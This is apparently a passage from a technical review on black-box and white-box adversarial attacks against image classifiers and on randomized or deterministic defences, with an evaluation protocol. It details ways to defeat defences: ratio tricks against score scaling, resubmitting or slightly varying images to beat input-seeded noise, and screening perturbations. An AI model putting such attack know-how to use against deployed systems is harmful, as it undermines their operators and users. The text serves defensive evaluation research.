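These are success rates of the Square Attack, with at most 1,000 queries in the first column and 10,000 in the others. Scaling remained the strongest of these defences, but in the last row the best attack succeeded twice as often as the attack that used single answers.

In a separate test with single answers, the success rate against the wider range rose only from 44.5% at 1,000 queries to 46.2% at 10,000. Dashtbani's group took this as a sign of robustness rather than mere delay. But a search stuck on a lucky low answer would produce the same flat curve, and the 75.7% in the table supports that explanation.

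An attacker can do better than averaging against this defence, because a common factor cancels out of a ratio. If $m = 5$, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 10, 5 and 0, but the gap between the first two is still half the gap between the first and third. Dividing the margin by the spread of the scores therefore gives the attacker a noise-free measure from a single query, and this measure still reaches zero at the decision boundary. The paper's threat model allows this, since the attacker sees the scaled scores and knows how the defence works, but the adaptive test used only averaging. A service that returns rounded probabilities would be harder to attack this way, because a large $m$ can make them round to ones and zeros.

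### A deterministic bias in place of noise

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, gave up randomness because attackers can average it away. If an answer has a bias $b$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared error after averaging $k$ answers is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. But a constant bias would cancel in the difference between the answers to two inputs, so the defence needs a bias that changes with the input.

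The method alters the returned probabilities without changing the top class. It chooses them so that the gradient of the returned margin points as far as possible from the true gradient, within a limit on the total change to the probabilities. This requires the derivatives of the scores with respect to the input and adds about 15% to the running time. The limit was 0.5, but the measured change on ImageNet averaged 0.58, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after optimizing them.

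With at most 1,000 queries, the Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. Random scaling from 0.5 to 10 reduced it to 47.3%, and input noise reduced it to 80.5%.

The explanation for this result is less certain. Javeri and colleagues proved that if the returned gradient differs from the true one by an angle $\theta$, the probability that random search makes a wrong decision is at least $\theta/180°$ minus a correction that grows with the step size. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle during a Square Attack was about 25° to 28°, which corresponds to about 15% wrong decisions for very small steps. An attacker who followed a gradient that was off by 28° would still make 88% of the possible progress. The angle alone therefore probably doesn't explain the drop in success, and Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish the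 cause.

The adaptive tests of gradient confusion used a vision transformer on ImageNet. An attack that averaged ten outputs succeeded on 24.0% of the images, and Pendulum, an attack that reverses direction after ten steps without progress, succeeded on 30.1%. Dashtbani's group had designed Pendulum against AAA, a deterministic defence that makes the attacker's loss rise and fall like a wave. Against AAA, it had raised the Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

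The ordinary Square Attack, however, succeeded on 33.8% of images with the same model and defence, so both adaptive attacks were weaker than the standard one. This is unsurprising for the averaging attack, because ten identical outputs contain no more information than one, and using ten queries per step leaves a tenth as many steps. The test therefore confirms that averaging does not remove the bias, but provides little evidence about an attacker who tries to work around it.

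Such an attacker might look for a measure of progress that the defence doesn't distort. On ImageNet, the method alters only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before it rescales them all, so the ratios among the other 980 remain correct. Neither adaptive attack used these ratios.

### Attacks outside the scope of these defences

None of these defences is claimed to withstand a white-box attacker. Someone with the weights can compute the original network's gradients directly and average over any noise in the input or features, as in the white-box attacks described earlier.

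They also make no claim about adversarial examples transferred from a substitute network, which take only one query to try. Qin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both left such attacks to future work. Qin's group argued that these attacks are hard to carry out in practice because attackers seldom have the training data.

Random scaling and gradient confusion never change the predicted class, so every adversarial example for the original network also fools the defended one. Nguyen's analysis of feature noise assumes that the average output equals the original output, in which case the adversarial examples stay the same. These defences deliberately mask the gradient to make adversarial examples harder to find through queries. Scaling and gradient confusion also offer little protection against decision-based attacks, which don't use the scores that these two methods alter.

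## Measuring the robustness of a random predictor

A random model may misclassify an altered image on one query and classify it correctly on the next. Robust accuracy is therefore well defined only once the evaluator states how many predictions to collect for each image and how to combine them.

### Four success criteria

Let $q$ be the probability that the model misclassifies a given altered input on one random draw. Evaluators have scored such inputs in four ways:

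| Criterion | Error counted for the input | If $q$ = 10% | If $q$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error over draws | $q$ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Error of the averaged prediction | 1 if the average favours a wrong class, otherwise 0 | Usually 0 | Usually 1 |
| Wrong ten times out of ten | $q^{10}$ | Practically 0 | 0.35 |
| Wrong at least once in 20 tries | $1-(1-q)^{20}$ | 0.88 | 1.00 |

An image that the model misclassifies in 10% of draws counts as robust under the ten-out-of-ten rule, but an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of fooling the system at least once.

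The ten-out-of-ten rule is suitable for claiming that an attack has broken a defence. Athalye and colleagues used it to show that their perturbations did not depend on lucky draws. A defender who uses the same rule will overstate the model's robustness, because an image that the model misclassifies with 90% probability on each draw still counts as robust 65% of the time.

The error of the averaged prediction is a suitable measure for a system that averages its passes. Feng and colleagues averaged 100 passes for each answer and counted it as correct if the true class had the highest mean probability. The definition of error has to include the rule for combining passes. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) distinguished three ways of predicting in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*: one pass without randomness, a majority vote over ten random passes,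 and the average of ten probability vectors. A vote and an average can disagree. If nine passes in a two-class problem give the true class a probability of 0.51 and the tenth gives it 0, the true class wins the vote nine to one, but its average probability is 0.46, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

A published average does not determine the score for repeated tries, so the evaluator has to estimate $q$ for each image separately. Suppose a one-pass system has an expected accuracy of 90%. If every image has a $q$ of 10%, only 12% survive 20 tries. If half the images never fail and the other half have a $q$ of 20%, 51% survive.

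### Persistent attackers

Lucas and colleagues argued against random defences on the grounds that an attacker can try repeatedly. They called this advantage the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a random classifier is right about an input with probability $p$ on each query, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. A deterministic version that reuses one draw for every query is either always right or always wrong about that input. Among many inputs with $p = 0.9$, it classifies about 90% correctly, however many times the attacker queries it.

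This holds only on average, although the paper presents it as a guarantee. If the reused draw is bad for a particular image, the deterministic version fails on that image every time, even though the random version would fail only sometimes.

To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes, as randomized smoothing does. The random version lost accuracy as the number of tries grew, even with the usual 100 copies per vote, while the deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant. The attacker in this test only resubmitted the same image, without computing gradients.

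Voting over many passes protects most images, but not those where each pass is barely more likely to be right than wrong. If each pass has a 90% chance of being right, a vote over 101 passes is practically never wrong. If the chance is 52%, the vote is wrong about a third of the time, and an attacker is nearly certain to succeed within ten tries.

### Deterministic versions for evaluators

Lucas and colleagues also argued that randomness makes a defence harder to test because it hides whether the underlying loss surface is smooth, weakens the black-box attacks that might expose masked gradients, and often forces the evaluator to design a special attack. They advised designers to avoid randomness where possible, and otherwise to evaluate a deterministic version of the defence as well.

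They built deterministic versions of three defences by resetting the random seed before each prediction. For randomized smoothing, PGD did equally well against the random and deterministic versions once the vote used about five noisy copies of the input. The results were also nearly identical for a defence that adds noise to the image and then refines it with an energy-based model, which scores how typical an input is of the training data.

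DiffPure behaved differently. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise. Three patterns thus added 21 points, even though an attacker who knows there are only three can run all of them at every step. This suggests that the attack worked poorly against changing noise. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that randomness hinders evaluators than that it contributes little to the measured robustness.

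A deterministic version also allows a search without gradients, which Lucas and colleagues call Subspace Grid-sweep:

1. Choose between one and six perpendicular directions in the space of images.
2. Divide the allowed perturbations along these directions into a grid, and classify the image at every grid point.
3. Test the same number of random points in the same subspace.
4. Run PGD restricted to the subspace, and compare which images each method can fool.

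A grid search over six directions with nine values each covers up to 531,441 points, but searching a grid over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would be impossible. The search also requires a deterministic model, because a random model can misclassify a point by chance. If that happened once in every 100,000 queries, searching all 531,441 points would produce about five false adversarial examples per image.

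The group tested the method on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence already known to obfuscate its gradients. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each search found, counting an image as vulnerable if at least one search succeeded on it within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

| Search | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
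| PGD, one start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

PGD with 20 starts missed nothing on the undefended network, but on the defended one it missed images that the grid found. The gap was widest in six dimensions, where the grid found every vulnerable image and PGD found 83% of them. The test can reveal bad gradients, but passing it doesn't prove the gradients are good, since PGD might succeed in a small subspace and still fail in the full input space. The test also doesn't measure robust accuracy, because the worst perturbation will rarely lie in the span of six directions chosen in advance.

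### Limits on queries

The threat model behind the Nag Factor assumes that queries are cheap and carry no risk. Suppose instead that each failed attempt gives the operator a chance $c$ of catching the attacker. The probability that the attacker succeeds before being caught is then

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,c}$$

For $q$ = 10%, this probability is 100% if nobody is watching, 69% if $c$ is 5%, and 18% if $c$ is 50%, so close monitoring removes much of the advantage. Limiting the number of attempts per account helps less, because attackers can share an image. If 20 people each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 88%.

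An attacker with white-box access can also run an altered image many times on a private copy of the model and submit it only if it fools the model on nearly every draw. Ge and colleagues used a similar strategy without access to the target's weights. They computed each perturbation against eight substitute networks at once, tested it on seven others, and kept it only if it fooled at least five of those seven. The screened examples were significantly more likely to fool the target.

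Screening changes what a success rate measures. Suppose the attacker can reach a $q$ of 90% on a fifth of the images and only 10% on the rest. The expected error over all images is 26%, but an attacker who can choose the image succeeds 90% of the time on the first try. An evaluator who reports results for screened examples should also report how many inputs passed.

### What repeated tries do to mixtures

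Another reply to Lucas and colleagues is that a random choice between classifiers can achieve a lower risk than any deterministic classifier. In the three-class example from the section on randomized ensembles, the mixture had a risk of one half, compared with two thirds for the best deterministic classifier.

That advantage depends on the attacker having only one try. Every input in the example has a one-half chance of failing on each try, so the mixture's risk is 75% after two tries and 97% after five. The deterministic rule's risk stays at two thirds because it protects the same input every time. More generally, an attacker with unlimited tries needs to fool only one member that the system sometimes selects, so the mixture is at least as vulnerable as its worst member. A designer who wants the gain from mixing therefore also has to limit retries.

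### Fixed seeds and seeds derived from the input

Fixing the seed removes the benefit of resubmitting an image, but it may also help an attacker who knows the seed, because PGD can then target the exact function used for prediction.

How much an attacker gains from knowing the noise depends on how much the system averages. Lucas and colleagues found essentially no advantage against smoothing with five or more copies. In the purification test described earlier, where the system ran only once per query, knowing the noise reduced robust accuracy from 47% to 17%.

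A known seed also invalidates the certificate of randomized smoothing, even if the measured accuracy stays the same. The certificate assumes that the noise vectors used for the votes are a random sample of all possible noise. An attacker who knows these vectors can search for a perturbation that causes misclassification under them, even if it would do so under few others.

If the seed is fixed but secret, the attacker can't compute the exact gradient, but identical queries always get the same answer. Black-box attacks then work without averaging, and an example that succeeds once will succeed every time. The operator could change the seed daily, but an attacker willing to wait would then get a new random draw each day.

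A predictor can derive its seed from the input, for instance with a hash function, so that identical images get identical answers and different images get different noise. This only keeps an attacker from gaining by resubmitting exactly the same image. Changing one pixel by the smallest possible amount produces a new seed, so the attacker can submit 20 nearly identical images instead of one image 20 times. If the hash function is public, a white-box attacker can test the variants offline. With a $q$ of 10%, the attacker needs to test ten variants on average to find one that succeeds, and can then submit only that one. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this offline search, so the attacker again faces fresh noise with each new variant.

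### An evaluation protocol

Feng and colleagues made seven recommendations based on errors they found in earlier evaluations of Bayesian networks. The protocol below includes these recommendations and adds steps for repeated tries and for choosing between attacks.

1. State the success criterion and attack the quantity that it scores. For a system that averages its predictions, this is the loss of the mean prediction. If the system also rejects uncertain inputs, the attack should lower the uncertainty as well.
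2. Keep dropout on and the normalization layers fixed. In common software libraries one switch controls both, so the evaluator has to select evaluation mode and then turn the dropout layers back on. Two passes on the same image should now differ. With the masks held fixed, the output for an image should not depend on the other images in the batch.
3. Apply the softmax only once. If the cross-entropy for ten classes never leaves the range from 1.46 to 2.46, the code is probably applying it twice.
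4. Record how many images have a gradient of exactly zero at each step. According to Feng and colleagues, the gradients should never vanish when an attack targets accuracy. If they do, the evaluator should correct the numerical problem, for example by rescaling the scores, before trusting any result.
5. Increase the passes per step, the number of steps and the budget, one at a time. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No model can then be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes, so a higher figure means that the attack is failing.
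6. Draw several sets of masks or weights, hold each one fixed, and attack the resulting networks as ordinary ones. If they resist too, noise is not the reason the attack fails. If they give way but the random model does not, the attack may be averaging too few draws, or the perturbations may not carry over to new ones.
7. Run attacks that do not use the model's gradients. Random search works best on the networks with fixed draws, where noise can't mislead it. Adversarial examples made for several other networks provide a second test.
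8. For each input, keep the most damaging perturbation that any attack found, then score it on fresh draws and report an interval.

The last step needs separate draws for choosing a perturbation and for scoring it. Suppose ten candidate perturbations each have a true error rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on ten draws. The highest of the ten measured error rates will be about 74% on average, by luck alone. Scoring the chosen perturbation on new draws removes this bias.

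Scoring also needs many draws. If a model classifies an image correctly 20 times out of 20, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is still 14%. At that error rate, an attacker with 20 more tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 correct answers in a row. The number of images also limits precision. A robust accuracy of 50% measured on 512 images has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points, however many draws each image receives.

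### AutoAttack for random models

Many evaluators rely on AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. Its standard version, for deterministic models, runs four attacks: two forms of APGD (PGD with a self-adjusting step size), FAB (which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary), and the Square Attack. The version for random models runs only APGD, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with a margin loss that is insensitive to the scale of the scores. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) used this version with 20 random passes per step to test a new defence.

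APGD adjusts its search by comparing losses, which are noisy in a random model. The attack starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. When noise dominates, about half the steps appear to raise the loss whatever the attack does. In a run of 100 steps, the first four checks come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, so the step size could fall to $\varepsilon/8$ by step 70 before the attack has made any progress. The "best" image may also have a high loss because of a lucky draw.

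The suite stops attacking an image after its first misclassification, which can distort the result in either direction. If an attack checks an image with a $q$ of 10% once per step, it is almost certain to see an error within 100 steps. The suite then counts the image as broken, which makes robust accuracy look too low. If the evaluator scores the finished images again with new noise, robust accuracy looks too high, because the suite stopped before finding a reliable perturbation. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) changes the suite to evaluate each candidate several times and keep the one that fools the model most consistently.

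The random version contains no gradient-free attack, so the evaluator has to add one. The evaluator should also check whether the code averages the predictions or the losses of the 20 passes.

### A defence published in September 2026

The defence that Habibi and colleagues tested uses neither adversarial training nor purification. Its network contains coupled oscillators, units that repeatedly adjust their state to those of their neighbours, and their starting states are random. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the results were:

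| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps, 5 passes per step | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 passes per step | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for random models, 20 passes per step | 76.63% |
| Adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The main result is 76.63%, averaged over five trained networks. The evaluation is more careful than many described earlier because it includes averaged gradients, several step counts, a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack.

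The last row nevertheless contradicts the headline result. Adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy more than white-box attacks on the defended network did, which is one of the five warning signs of masked gradients. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. They are reassured that the Square Attack lowered it less than the white-box attacks did, but random outputs hinder that attack whether or not gradients are masked. The accuracy to quote is therefore at most 70.59%, and it would probably be lower if an image counted as robust only when it withstood every attack.

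They also claim a lead of 5.34 points over DiffPure's published accuracy of 71.29%. The transfer attack alone removes this lead, and other researchers had already reduced DiffPure's accuracy to well below that figure.

The noise is probably not the attacker's main obstacle, because a similar network with fixed starting states, trained with slightly different settings, had a robust accuracy of 76.81%, almost the same as the random one. This network is the deterministic counterpart that Lucas and colleagues had asked for. It is also much easier to test, since an evaluator could run standard AutoAttack on it, with all four attacks and no averaging. If transferred examples still did more damage, the cause would have to be the oscillators or the loss function, not the sampling.

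The paper's results also suggest a better source of transferred examples. When each oscillator had four dimensions instead of two, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 92.06%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues think that the two-dimensional oscillators hold each other in place and so resist the perturbation. But both networks may be vulnerable, with only the four-dimensional one having usable gradients. Adversarial examples made on the four-dimensional network might transfer to the two-dimensional one better than those from a ResNet-50, because the two architectures are nearly the same, but the published transfer test used only the ResNet-50.

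PGD always used five passes per step and AutoAttack always used 20, so the results don't show whether more passes would lower the accuracy. The evaluation did not raise the budget to the point where the model failed. The reported spread of 0.76 points measures differences between trained networks, not between random draws. The paper defines robust accuracy without saying how many draws decide whether an image counts as misclassified, and it does not report a score for repeated tries.
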